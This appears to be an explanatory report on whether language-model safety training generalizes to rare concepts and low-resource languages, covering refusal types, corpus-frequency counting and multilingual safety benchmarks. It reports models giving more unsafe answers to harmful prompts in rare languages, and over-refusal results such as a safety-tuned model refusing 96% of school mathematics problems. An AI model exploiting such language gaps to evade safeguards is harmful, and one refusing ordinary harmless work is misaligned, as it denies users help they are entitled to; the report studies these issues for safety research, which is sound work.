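# Does safety training generalize equally to frequent and rare concepts?

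## What safety training teaches and what counts as a rare concept

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to behave safely in other ways. This training uses a limited set of examples, but the public then asks the model about almost anything, in many languages, including obscure people and trades that no example mentioned. Whether the model behaves as safely on rare subjects as on common ones depends on what it learned from the examples.

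### From predicting text to declining requests

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model very large amounts of text, much of it from the web, and after each batch adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. This stage does not reward the model for answering questions or for declining them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later stages, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

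Safety training is usually part of those later stages, which are called post-training. It tends to begin with supervised examples that pair a request with the answer the developer wants. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked a model trained only to be helpful for a way into a neighbour's wifi, and it gave them one. They had the model criticise and rewrite its answer, then used the rewritten answer, which calls the plan an invasion of privacy and advises against it, as the training target. The model learns to produce that answer to that request token by token, as it learned everything else.

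Reinforcement learning from preferences uses judgements of whole answers. For the wifi request, one answer might name an app for the job and another might decline and explain why. A person marks the better one (in Bai and colleagues' work, another model did this for harmlessness, following written principles). A preference model trained on many such comparisons can score any answer, and reinforcement learning then shifts the assistant towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimization, a newer method, learns from the pairs directly, without a separate preference model. The behaviour that markers reward can spread further than intended. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers favoured evasive replies to harmful inputs, and the assistant sometimes stayed evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question.

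Lambert thinks preference training generalizes far better across domains than supervised tuning. Supervised tuning teaches the model what to write after text close to its examples, while preference training also teaches it what to avoid. This is a judgement about post-training as a whole, not a finding about rare concepts.

Safety training uses far less data than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full training recipe for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining took up to 5.9 trillion tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all the family's post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of that, and most of it is unrelated to safety. Three safety datasets supply 110,295 of the 2,152,112 prompts (about 5%) in the supervised stage of the Instruct version. In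 the preference stage, safety prompts are 26,671 of 259,922 (about 10%). A few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour considerably, but the safety examples can cover only a fraction of the topics in its pretraining data.

### Three kinds of safe answer

"Refusal" covers behaviours with different causes. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts built on shared templates, such as a question about how to find someone's phone number. If the person is fictional, the model should decline because there is nothing to know, which is a knowledge refusal. If the person is real and the number is private, the model should decline because answering could do harm, which is a safety refusal. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction and criticizes existing collections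 of refusals for often covering only the "should not" kind.

Training sets can mix the two. One of Olmo 3's three safety datasets is CoCoNot. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* describes CoCoNot's expected responses, which range from a flat refusal, to an admission that the model cannot do the task, to an answer with a disclaimer about possible errors.

The third behaviour is a safe partial answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give one. A question about the methods of car thieves, for instance, may get a broad overview of what is commonly known, without the detail that would help someone steal a car. During reinforcement learning each answer receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

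*r* = *h* × *s*

A clearly unsafe answer has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal is safe but has a low *h*, so it gets little reward. In a controlled comparison with ordinary refusal training, human reviewers rated the two models about equally safe (0.90 against 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1). They found the model with the new training more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

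This matters for measurement because the most common metric is the harmful refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A safe overview of car theft can lower that rate because it isn't a refusal. The companion measure is over-refusal, how often a model refuses harmless requests, and neither measure is very informative alone. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) took a version of Llama 3 that had lost its safeguards and trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with about 22,000 ordinary instructions. The trained model refused all but 1.4% of requests on one benchmark of harmful requests, but it also refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems.

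### Two kinds of frequency

In any large body of text, a few people, places and activities appear on millions of pages, while most concepts appear on only a handful. These rare concepts make up the long tail. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends on how many pretraining documents are relevant to it, and that the link is causal as well as correlational. Larger models did better on the long tail, but the models of that year were still far from mastering it.

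A concept can be rare in two senses. It can have low pretraining frequency, meaning that it seldom occurs in the pretraining text, whether measured by counting its name or by some proxy. It can also have low safety-data coverage, meaning that neither it nor anything close to it occurs much in the safety-training examples. Concepts that are scarce on the web will often be scarce in safety data too, but the two measures are only loosely related.

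Languages show how loosely safety coverage follows frequency in training text. Researchers sort languages into high, medium and low resource tiers by how much training text exists in them. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 21 safety resources for French, Swahili and Hausa, which they placed in the high, middle and low tiers respectively. Counting only material originally written in each language, French and Swahili each had data for four of six harm categories, and Hausa had data for two. Swahili had native misinformation data from an election, while French had only translations. For self-harm, Hausa had neither native nor translated data. By a common measure based on the share of web text, Swahili would drop into the low tier beside Hausa, which makes its coverage look even less like a by-product of frequency. The audit covers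 public datasets, some of them made for testing rather than training, and a company's private data may look different.

Gaps also occur within topics that a developer means to cover. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a "data-coverage problem" in which some harmful prompts never yield an acceptable refusal, so the training data has no refusal examples for them without a special remedy.

Coverage depends on how close the training examples are to the relevant cases, as well as on how many there are. When Xue and colleagues replaced their 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless requests, each adapted from a harmful training example, refusals of the mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%. However, the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8%.

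Crossing the two frequencies gives four cases. The examples below are illustrations; nobody has counted them in a real training set.

| | Many safety examples | Few or no safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Common in pretraining | Getting into a neighbour's wifi | Ruining a rival's sourdough starter before a baking contest |
| Rare in pretraining | A savings-club fraud known in one district, which a dataset author from there happened to write up | Rigging a board game that people play in two or three villages |

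The sourdough case is worrying because the model knows the concept well enough to be useful, but safety training never covered it. The model can do little more than guess about the village board game, so the honest response is often a knowledge refusal.

*Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports a small experiment on image-generation models tuned to refuse to draw feet. The models refused most prompts that used the word, but when a prompt used a rare expression with the same meaning, only one model ever refused. Trainers cannot test a model on an expression they do not know. The tuning targeted a single everyday word, so the result shows that such a gap can occur, but not how often it does in commercial models.

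The table's rows are meant to separate what a model knows from what it doesn't, and frequency is only a proxy for that. If larger models learn more rare concepts, those concepts will move up from the bottom row, and the worrying cell will grow unless safety data grows with it. The rows and columns can also overlap, because some developers put safety material into pretraining, where it counts toward both frequencies. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes a pipeline that scores web documents for risk and builds a safety corpus from them. The resulting model kept more of its safety through later fine-tuning than one with ordinary safety training, but was somewhat less useful in general.

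### Two rival predictions

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken* that capabilities generalize further than safety training does. Whether that holds for rare concepts depends on how refusal works in the model.

If refusal is one shared mechanism, triggered whenever the model recognises harm, it should extend to any rare concept the model has learned. For example, a model that has learned what a sourdough starter is, and that spoiling someone else's property is wrong, should refuse to help ruin someone's starter even if safety training never mentioned sourdough. But if refusal is a set of surface patterns learned from the wording and topics of the training examples, it should fail wherever those examples were sparse, however well the model has learned the subject.

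Both accounts predict trouble with concepts the model does not understand at all, so failures on the most obscure inputs are not evidence for one over the other. A more informative test uses concepts that the model can explain correctly when asked but that its safety data barely covers. As coverage falls across such concepts, the shared-mechanism account predicts that the rate at which the model refuses harmful requests will stay flat, while the patchwork account predicts that it will decline.

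Some evidence favours the shared mechanism. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes training an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, to stay within its authorisation even when a violation would be to its advantage. On 24 new tasks it committed fewer violations than before training, including when the permission was worded differently and when each account had its own limit instead of the single overall limit used in training. When the permission was widened, the agent used it. The agent therefore seems to have learned what permission means. However, the new tasks were not rare ones, and their underlying logic was much the same as in training.

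The patchwork account draws on an experiment by Xue and colleagues, who took the harmful requests from a training set and had another model remove the harmful intent while keeping everything else. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet, for example, became one about opening it legally. After training on refusals alone, Llama 2 refused 94.7% of these harmless requests. The researchers then reworded them in three steps, each further from the original, and the refusal rate went to 94.4%, 92.0% and 61.9%. The model had learned to associate refusal with harmless details such as cabinets and offices, and this effect weakened slowly with distance. Even the most distant versions were refused far more often than before training, when the rate was only 3.2%. Every test request was harmless, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have answered a harmful request at the same distance.

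Stock phrases are compatible with a patchwork of crude triggers, and equally with a good harm detector that always produces the same response. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,000 harmful and 1,000 ordinary instructions. A single five-word opening accounted for over 20% of the replies to harmful instructions, against about 1% for ordinary ones. When they trained a model to give one fixed refusal, it learned the sentence about as quickly as an arbitrary fixed sentence unrelated to the request, but it also gave the refusal to harmful prompts it had not trained on.

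How well a model fits its training examples also doesn't predict how well safe behaviour will generalize. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), models learned to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher in drone navigation and in an office-software task. Training errors were similar for both teachers, but the safe teacher's behaviour was considerably harder to reproduce on new tasks.

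Pretraining may also affect how far refusal spreads. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares small models that learned two copying tasks under a balanced or an imbalanced curriculum and then learned to refuse one of the tasks. Refusal spread to the other task much more in the balanced group. Only 22 of the 100 balanced models had learned both tasks well enough to be compared, and copying tasks are very different from human language. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the same safety examples will generalize equally far in every model.

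### Looking inside the model

A refusal rate shows how often a model refuses, but not why. A model that helps ruin the sourdough may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. To tell which happened, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a prompt.

A direction is a vector in those activations that corresponds to a property, such as harmfulness or familiarity. Son and colleagues computed theirs from matched pairs, in which one prompt calls for a refusal and a near-identical control does not:

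*d* = average of (activations for the refused prompt − activations for its control)

The subtraction largely cancels out topic and phrasing, leaving roughly what refusal adds. Doing this separately for knowledge refusals and safety refusals gives two directions. At the layer where the two were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 across six models, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

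A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. Son and colleagues trained one to tell safety refusals from their controls, then tested it on knowledge refusals, where it was right 80 to 86% of the time. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was right only 58 to 63% of the time on safety refusals, slightly better than chance. This suggests that the two behaviours overlap, but a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

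Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe for harmfulness scores three harmful prompts at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones at 0.5 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six harmful–harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

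Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, since the model may compute that a request is harmful without using that information. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations or removing it while the model runs, then checking whether the behaviour changes. The behaviour did change in several earlier studies of refusal that Son and colleagues cite.

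## How to measure how often a concept occurs in training

To find out whether a model behaves worse on rare concepts, a tester first has to know which concepts are rare. If the developer has published the training text, the tester can count how often a concept occurs in pretraining. Most commercial developers keep that text secret, so the tester has to estimate. In both cases, it is harder to measure how well the safety data covers a concept.

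### Counting in an open corpus

Dolma is the text collection on which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained its OLMo models. It contains trillions of tokens, too many to scan for every query. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that avoids these scans by using a suffix array. A suffix is the text from a given position to the end, and the array lists every suffix in alphabetical order. For the word "banana" the order is *a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana*. Each occurrence of "an" begins a suffix, and sorting puts those suffixes next to each other. The engine only has to find the first and last of them (*ana* and *anana*, second and third in the list) to count two occurrences.

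In the real index, the units are tokens instead of letters, and the array stores positions instead of text. The engine finds the two ends of the block of matches by binary search, which halves the remaining list at each step, so doubling the corpus adds one step. Counting a phrase in RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, takes under 20 milliseconds on average. In an example from infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the guide to its public search service, "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama.

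Counting a single name can mislead, since "Mercury" is a planet, a metal and a singer. To find out whether the text connects two things, testers count co-occurrences instead. For an experiment on making a model forget facts, described in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) counted how often each pair, such as a country and its capital, appeared together within a 200-token span of Dolma v1.7. They then divided the pairs into three buckets of equal size. The median count in the top bucket was at least 100 times that in the bottom one. Such a wide gap is sensible because these counts are too noisy for a twofold difference to mean much.

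The same kind of query can pair a concept with a harm. For example, a tester could count how often "sourdough starter" appears near "kill" or "ruin" to check whether the training data includes ways to destroy a starter. Most matches would probably come from bakers worried about their own starters, but the same information would help someone who wanted to destroy one.

Some features of Infini-gram can make its counts inaccurate. By default, it allows at most 100 tokens between two terms, so a tester has to raise this limit to search within 200 tokens. When a term has more than 50,000 matches, the engine estimates the co-occurrence count from a random subset of documents. This estimate can be zero even for two ordinary words, such as "birds" and "oil" in the documentation's example. Infini-gram also matches exact tokens, so a tester has to join spelling variants with OR.

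Concepts should be counted in the corpus the model was trained on. The service lists an index of Dolma v1.7, with 2.6 trillion tokens, and several for OLMo 2, but none for Dolma 3, which Ai2 used to train Olmo 3. Researchers can build one from the published data; indexing RedPajama took Liu and colleagues about two days on one large machine. Ettinger and colleagues released both a pool of 9 trillion tokens and the mix of roughly 6 trillion that they drew from it. The counts should come from the mix, which repeats some documents because they scored well for quality.

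Searching for a single name misses mentions of a concept under its other names. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, used an entity linker, a program that identifies which Wikipedia entry a stretch of text refers to. They counted how often the text mentions an entity under any name and how often it uses one particular name. *LMEnt* (2025) finds that linked mentions estimate the frequency of a fact more accurately than string counts do. A method in *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) needs less computation. It allows for aliases, ignores capitalization, and counts every sentence that contains both of the entities a fact connects. Any sentence that names both the Boeing 747 and Boeing therefore counts as a mention of who manufactures the aircraft, whatever the sentence says about them.

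It is worth reading a sample of the matching documents before trusting any of these totals. Ai2 (2025) also offers OlmoTrace, which lets a user ask Olmo a question and see which training documents contain text that matches the answer.

### Proxies for a closed corpus

When the corpus is secret, the nearest substitute is the public web. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly publishes copies of a large part of it, and most developers draw on these. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compressed the index enough to make three crawls from early 2025 searchable. They contain about 28 terabytes of text, which is under 3% of everything Common Crawl holds. Developers also filter the web heavily and add books, code and licensed text, so the ranking of concepts by count is more trustworthy than the counts themselves. Infini-gram mini searches raw bytes, so a search for "art"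 also finds "party".

For languages, the usual proxy is the share of Common Crawl's pages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the common thresholds:

| Resource tier | Share of Common Crawl | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | Above 1% | Russian, Vietnamese, Indonesian |
| Medium | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Bengali |
| Low | Below 0.1% | Tamil, Urdu, Swahili |

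These tiers are conventions. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) notes that there is no universal cutoff and bases its own on the share of websites instead of pages. Bengali is a medium-resource language in the table above but a low-resource one in MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful prompts in several languages. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about "low-resource languages" partly because they tested different ones. The bottom tier is also very broad. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* counts 122 language codes in it for one 2026 crawl, and a language just under the cutoff has far more text than one with a few hundred pages.

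Common Crawl estimates each language's share using a language detector called CLD2, counting only the first language that CLD2 returns for each page. Detectors make mistakes, especially with small languages, and Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) is a benchmark for measuring these errors in 109 languages. According to *Lost in Translation* (2023), web text in low- and medium-resource languages is also more often pornographic, nonsensical or not language at all, so a language with a 0.05% share may have much less usable text than that figure suggests. A model can also learn about a concept in English and recognise it in Swahili, so a language's share is a poor guide to how well the model knows any one subject in that language.

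For people, places and works, a common proxy is the number of views of their Wikipedia pages. Views measure what people read, while a model learns from what people wrote, and the two diverge over time. A politician who won an election last month has many views but may hardly appear in a corpus collected a year earlier. Using views from before the model's training cutoff helps, as does Infini-News' *API v2*, which counts phrases in news text by crawl year. The worse problem is that most obscure people and places have no Wikipedia page, so a test built on page views leaves out much of the long tail it was meant to examine.

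Topics have no ready-made page count, but depth in a taxonomy, a tree that divides broad subjects into narrower ones, is a rough substitute. Fraud might contain insurance fraud, which might contain false claims for hail damage. Each narrower topic usually appears in fewer documents. But depth also depends on how finely someone chose to divide the subject. The domestic dog is many levels down in a zoological taxonomy, yet a great many web pages mention dogs. Depth is therefore more reliable for comparing a topic with its own parent than with a topic on another branch.

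None of these proxies handles synonyms well. A familiar thing can have a rare name, and the name is what appears in the prompt. A tester can at least check how accurate a proxy is by first applying it to a few hundred concepts in Dolma, where the true counts are available.

### Does frequency still predict what a model knows?

Early studies gave strong evidence that models perform better on concepts that are more common in training. Kandpal and colleagues linked factual accuracy to the number of relevant pretraining documents, and Mallen and colleagues found in 2023 that models performed poorly on questions about entities with few Wikipedia views. Udandarao and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on images and captions need exponentially more examples of a concept for each equal gain in performance.

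The link between mentions and knowledge holds in newer models, but it is imperfect because a model's answers also depend on which name the question uses. Nishida and colleagues asked 13 models the same factual questions under different names for the same entity. Pythia-12B, an older open model, correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ but identified Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, as an actor. It also gave the wrong sport for José García Castro, but the right one when the question used his nickname, Pepillo II. Small spelling changes did little harm, while aliases and abbreviations did much more. Newer models such as Qwen 3 and GPT-4o-mini were not fully consistent either.

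For the models with public training data, accuracy rose with both the entity's total frequency and the frequency of the particular name. Partial correlations help separate the two by measuring how closely each frequency tracks accuracy after accounting for the other. In OLMo 2, the partial correlation for total frequency was 0.132 in the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and 0.064 in the largest (32 billion). In Pythia, it was higher in the largest model than in the smallest, so the decline isn't a general effect of scale. All these correlations are low partly because the two frequencies overlap so much that controlling for one removes much of the other. The analysis left out entities and names that the linker never found in the corpus, so it doesn't cover the rarest cases.

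Results on PopQA, the question set that Mallen and colleagues built to include unpopular entities, suggest that general progress has done little for the long tail at a given model size. The comparisons in Ettinger and colleagues include these two pairs of older and newer models, each with 32 billion parameters:

| Model | Competition mathematics (MATH) | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 80.2% | 28.0% |
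| Qwen 3 | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 49.2% | 37.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | 96.2% | 30.9% |

Olmo nearly doubled its mathematics score while its knowledge of obscure entities got worse. These are open models from 2025 and earlier, and the best commercial models of late 2026 very likely know more. Nobody outside the companies can plot the commercial models' accuracy against frequency, because outsiders don't have the training data.

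Later training doesn't easily fill gaps in a model's knowledge. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes models that continued pretraining on documents with updated facts. The best predictor of whether a model learned the new facts about an entity was how common that entity already was. Models learned facts about common entities but later lost them, and they never learned the new facts about several rare entities.

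Raw frequency also leaves out competition between patterns. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a tiny model that learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", and was right on 94% of such tests early in training. Later in the run it scored near zero, although the supporting examples were still in the data, because it had come to predict the more common "he" instead. On a corpus of children's stories, where "she" follows a girl's name much more often, the model kept the rule in all nine runs. The collapse did not appear in public models with 410 million parameters or more, so it probably matters little for this kind of simple rule in current systems. Still, the result shows that what a model retains can depend on how often the text supports a pattern compared with competing patterns. *LMEnt* suggests that when a fact first appears in training may also matter.

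Concept frequency is useful for choosing which concepts to include in a safety test, but it is a poor guide to what the model knew about them. Asking the model a direct question about each concept is a better way to find out.

### What is in the safety data

Commercial developers rarely publish their safety examples, and the public web is no substitute because people write or generate these examples specifically for safety training. Open recipes show what such data can look like. The supervised stage of Olmo 3 Instruct includes 110,295 safety prompts from three datasets: 49,965 from WildJailbreak, 49,373 from WildGuardMix and 10,957 from CoCoNot. For the Think version, Ettinger and colleagues reused the safety prompts from Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 project. Reusing prompts is efficient, but it also carries over any gaps in the topics they cover. The reinforcement learning data for Think covers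 mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate category for safety.

Totals like these don't show which concepts the examples cover. Automatic labels don't help much either. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports that a safety classifier flagged 2.6% of the Tulu post-training data and 0.9% of another open set, SmolTalk, as unsafe. One of the flagged examples only gave medical advice. Such a classifier may well label a harmful request with a good refusal as safe, even though that is the kind of example a tester wants to count.

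A dataset's reported size can also exceed what a developer can use. In their audit of safety data in three languages, Onuoha and colleagues found a Swahili resource whose 101,014 labelled items came from three collections already on their list. Another dataset was described as having 986 Hausa prompts, but its makers had released only 300. A third had 1.91 million samples in 17 languages, with no count for each, and included neither Swahili nor Hausa. *Safety for Whom?* tries to keep prompts that never yield an acceptable refusal, either by generating more answers or by attaching a refusal that doesn't mention the topic. The second method keeps the prompt in the count, but the training example doesn't explain what was wrong with that request.

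If the dataset is open, a tester can examine individual prompts instead of relying on totals. One approach is to convert every safety prompt into an embedding, a vector that places texts with similar meanings near each other, and count the prompts close to the concept. A search for "sourdough" would miss a request to spoil a neighbour's yoghurt culture, but this method can identify it as related to the sourdough case. There is no agreed cutoff distance, so testers should report counts at several distances.

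### How much a random sample leaves out

A simple model gives an idea of how large the gaps might be. Take a million concepts and suppose that the chance of a request being about any one of them is proportional to 1/rank, so the second most common concept comes up half as often as the first. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 is about 14.39, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The concept at rank *r* then has probability

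*p* = 1 / (14.39 × *r*)

If we draw *N* safety examples at random from the same distribution, each one misses the concept with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is very close to exp(−*Np*). With 10,000 draws, the concept at rank 10 appears in about 69 examples on average and is practically certain to appear at least once. The concept at rank 1,000 appears in 0.69 examples on average and has an even chance of being missed. At rank 100,000, the chance of a miss is over 99%.

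Each missed concept takes its own share of requests with it, so the expected share of requests about concepts that no example covers is

unseen mass = Σ *p* × exp(−*Np*)

where the sum runs over all million concepts. Replacing the sum with an integral gives a good approximation:

unseen mass ≈ [ln(14,390,000 / *N*) − 0.58] / 14.39

| Safety examples drawn | Different concepts among them | Unseen mass |
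|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 5,300 | 47% |
| 100,000 | About 37,500 | 31% |
| 1,000,000 | About 217,000 | 15% |

Because the relationship is logarithmic, ten times as many examples reduce the unseen share by only 16 percentage points. Olmo 3's 110,295 prompts would leave about 30% unseen if they were a random draw. They aren't, because people who write safety data aim at serious harms, so the prompts should cover those harms better than a random draw would and cover other concepts less well. The unseen share also depends on how finely one divides concepts. With 10,000 broad concepts instead of a million narrow ones, and the same 1/rank pattern, 10,000 draws leave 18% unseen.

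A model can be safe on a concept it never saw in training, because training generalizes. A model that has learned to refuse help with poisoning a dog may need no separate example for a ferret. The calculation doesn't account for this because it treats every concept independently.

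## How to test safe behaviour across languages

Language is the easiest kind of rarity to test. A tester can give a model the same harmful request in English and in Swahili, which keeps the harm roughly constant but greatly changes how much training text the model has seen in that language. If a model refuses whenever it recognises harm, it should refuse in both languages. The comparison can be wrong if the translation slightly changes the request's meaning, or if the model barely understands the request and gives a useless answer that looks safe.

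### What researchers believed by 2024

The first benchmarks suggested that models are safest in English and become less safe as languages become rarer. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) built XSafety, a set of 2,800 prompts in each of ten widely spoken languages, and tested four models on it. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 1.0% of the time in English and 15.9% on average in the other nine languages, with a high of 37.4% in Bengali. The other three models also did worse on average outside English. Most of the English prompts were translated from Chinese, so English had no advantage as the original language.

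Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, compared resource tiers. Native speakers translated 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages, three from each tier, to make MultiJail. These are the shares of unsafe answers when users simply asked the question:

| Model | English | High tier | Medium tier | Low tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% |
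| GPT-4 | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% |

The English rates come from two and three unsafe answers out of 315, too few for a precise ratio between English and anything else. Each tier has 945 prompts, but a single language can dominate the average. ChatGPT's unsafe rate in Bengali was 28.25%, and without Bengali its low-tier average would be about 8.3%, below its medium tier. GPT-4's low tier would still have the highest unsafe rate of its tiers without Bengali, at about 8.9%.

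Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tested whether safety training closes the gap by comparing Llama 2 before and after training in five high-resource and five low-resource languages. Before training, the harmful rates were similar, at 77.4% in the high-resource languages and 80.4% in the low-resource ones. In Meta's official chat version, they were 35.6% and 57.0%. Those are reductions of 41.8 and 23.4 percentage points, although the paper's text gives them as 45% and "around 20%".

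Shen and colleagues then ran their own safety training on examples translated into all ten languages. Supervised tuning lowered the harmful rate by 20.0 points in the high-resource group and 9.8 in the low-resource group. Because training helped the low-resource group less even with examples in its own languages, the researchers concluded that the bottleneck was pretraining, which had included too little text in those languages for the model to make good use of the examples.

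Their harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers, which greatly affects the comparison. The chat model gave a relevant response to only 36.8% of prompts in the low-resource languages, compared with 90.8% in the high-resource languages. Multiplying each harmful rate by the share of relevant responses gives a rough estimate of how many of *all* prompts led to harmful answers, about 32% in the high-resource group and 21% in the low-resource group. The chat model therefore gave harmful answers to a smaller share of prompts in the low-resource languages, because it usually failed to give a relevant answer. GPT-4, which understood more, still gave harmful answers more often in low-resource languages when all prompts are counted, at about 22% in nine low-resource languages and under 1% in nine high-resource ones.

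The share of all prompts that get unsafe answers is closer to the harm users would meet today, while the share of relevant answers that are unsafe is a better guide to what might happen once the model understands the language. A model may seem safer in a language than in English only because it can't understand the prompts, so *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) recommends reporting a comprehension rate next to the unsafe rate.

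Some results from 2024 did not fit well with the simple rule that models are less safe in languages with less training text. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) tested models with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of the European Union's 24 official languages. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 accepted harmful prompts more often in languages with fewer resources, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B showed no clear trend. Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Lost in Translation*, found inconsistent safety even among European languages with plenty of training text. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that even high-resource languages other than English received minimal attention.

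### Splitting an unsafe rate into its causes

If a model gives more unsafe answers in Swahili, the cause may be the model, the language, or a few badly translated prompts. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on the MultiJail prompts. Most models ran under four sampling settings, which control how random the output is, for 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each of ten languages, producing about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, counting as safe either a clear refusal or a refusal that added only general, non-actionable information.

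The analysis borrows from school examinations. A raw mark mixes up how good the pupil is with how hard the paper was. Item response theory estimates both together, using the pattern of which pupils got which questions right. Here the models are the pupils, the prompts are the questions, and a safe answer is a correct one:

P(safe) = sigmoid( *α* × [ (*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*) ] )

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and larger numbers come closer to 100%. The first inner bracket is the model's ability to stay safe, and the second is the difficulty it faces.

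| Term | Depends on | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *θ* (theta) | Model | How robustly safe the model is in English |
| *δ* (delta) | Model and language | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| *β* (beta) | Prompt | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| *γ* (gamma) | Language | Difficulty that the language adds for every model and prompt |
| *τ* (tau) | Prompt and language | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
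| *α* (alpha) | Prompt | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the reference, so *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are zero there. Take a model with *θ* = 1.5 and a fairly easy prompt with *β* = −1 and *α* = 1. In English the chance of a safe answer is

sigmoid(1.5 − (−1)) = sigmoid(2.5) ≈ 92%

Now suppose that for Swahili *δ* = −0.3, *γ* = 0.4 and *τ* = 0.8. The chance becomes

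sigmoid((1.5 − 0.3) − (−1 + 0.4 + 0.8)) = sigmoid(1.0) ≈ 73%

The number inside the sigmoid has dropped by 1.5, and *τ*, the effect specific to this prompt in Swahili, accounts for 0.8 of that, or 53%. Without *τ*, the model would be safe 86% of the time. A developer who saw only the fall from 92% to 73% might order more Swahili safety data, but reading the prompt should come first.

The results also depend on *α*. With the study's average value of 2.72, the same numbers would give 99.9% in English and 94% in Swahili.

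One difficulty is that changes in *γ* and *τ* can cancel out. If we add 1 to the Swahili *γ* and subtract 1 from *τ* for every Swahili prompt, all the predictions stay the same. To address this, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 anchor prompts that seemed to behave alike in every language and held *τ* close to zero for them. They also used a statistical prior that pulls most other values of *τ* towards zero.

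The researchers tested the choice of anchors on simulated data. When half of the prompts had language-specific gaps, with a mix of directions similar to the real data's, 27% of the chosen anchors had such gaps, although anchors should have none. When all the gaps ran in one direction, the figure was 60%, which is worse than picking anchors at random. So if a large share of prompts really is harder outside English, the method may attribute to the language a difference that comes from the prompts. The ranking of individual gaps also depends on the reference language. When the researchers replaced English with each of the other languages in turn, the lists of the 100 largest gaps had an average overlap of 0.38, where 1 means identical lists. That is far above chance, but developers shouldn't treat any one list as final.

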